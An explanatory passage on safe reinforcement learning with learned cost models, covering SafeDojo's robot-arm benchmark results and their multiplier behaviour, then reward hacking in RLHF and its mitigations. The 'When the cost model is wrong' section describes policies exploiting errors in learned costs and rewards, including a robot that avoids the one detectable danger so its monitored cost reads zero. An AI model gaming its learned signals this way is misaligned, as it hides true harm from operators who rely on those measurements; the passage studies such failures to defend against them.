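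The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, with a limit of 0.2. This average replaces the discounted sum of costs in the formal statement of the problem and can differ greatly from it. A run with a contact probability of 1 on three steps and 0 on the others has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the limit.

SafeLIBERO, the simulated benchmark, places obstacles near the target object in Level I and along the arm's path in Level II. All methods were trained only on Level I. SafeVLA is an earlier constrained method that does not use a world model, and WMPO uses a world model without constraints.

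| Method | Success, Level I | Success without collision, Level I | Success, Level II | Success without collision, Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 55.8% | 46.1% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

SafeDojo's gain of about 8 points over SafeVLA on Level I comes from completing more tasks. About 17% of successful runs involved a collision under each of these methods, compared with 26% under WMPO. On Level II, SafeDojo and SafeVLA were practically equal. In tests of five tasks on a real robot arm, SafeDojo had the best average results, with 76% success and 70% success without collision, but the number of trials was modest.

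The multiplier's starting value mattered more than its adjustment during training. On one task, starting at 0.3 gave 48% success without collision, and keeping the multiplier fixed at 0.3 gave 46%. Starting at 0.2 gave 58%, and starting at 0.6 gave 26%. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and an excess cost of 0.1 changes the multiplier by just 0.005 per update, so training had little time to correct a poor starting value. The chosen policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit, so by complementary slackness a converged multiplier would be zero. In so short a run, the multiplier worked more like a hand-tuned fixed penalty.

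*SafeDojo* acknowledges that staying within the limit on predicted cost does not establish that the robot meets the original constraint in deployment.

### When the cost model is wrong

The same reservation applies to every method that limits a learned cost. The constraint limits harm as estimated by the cost model, and training favours policies that score well under that estimate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls this problem optimisation amplification, in which strong enough optimisation turns small errors in a learned signal into systematic exploitation.

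This can do far more damage than the random gaps in the delivery robot's log, which caused an 11% excess. Suppose the robot can drive fast in two ways that earn the same reward, but its sensor detects the danger of only one. The robot will learn to always use the other. Its measured cost will be 0, although its true cost is 10. The multiplier will also fall to zero, so an operator who monitors it would conclude that the limit does not bind.

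The cost models in Safe RLHF made many errors. The first-round model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or harmful, but after the researchers added prompts from their attacks, accuracy was 84.5% in the second round and 85.9% in the third. The final harmful rate of 2.45% is credible because people labelled the responses. A cost model with a 14% error rate could not have established such a low figure alone.

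One way to limit the effect of errors in a learned model is to combine several models, so that a policy can't score well by exploiting the errors of only one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues for doing this with reward models. However, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that errors can persist when the models share them. Models trained on the same comparisons may easily share errors.

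Engineers can also keep the policy close to the reference model, where the learned scores are more reliable. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* reports that a KL penalty can fail if a few responses have extremely wrong scores. For example, the reference model might write one kind of nonsense once in a million responses, and the reward model might mistakenly give it a score of 1,000. Raising its share to 1% adds about 10 to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08. Limiting the range of the signal removes this danger. The paper's method uses the estimated probability that people would prefer the response to a reference response, which cannot exceed 1. The violation costs in Constrained GRPO also cannot exceed 1, but a bounded signal can still be wrong about which responses are harmful.

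*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to the responses that a policy selects as best, while still fitting the human comparisons. The reward stays high only where the data support it. A cost model trained on the same principle would tend to overestimate harm in unfamiliar responses, so the policy would probably refuse more often.

Measuring harm separately and repeatedly is the safeguard that relies least on the learned cost model. If people label 300 randomly sampled responses and find none harmful, the true rate on such prompts is below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever errors the cost model makes. This bound applies only to the policy tested, the kind of prompts sampled and the harms the labellers can recognise. Dai and colleagues therefore had to collect new attacks and labels in each later round, at what they describe as substantial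 expense.
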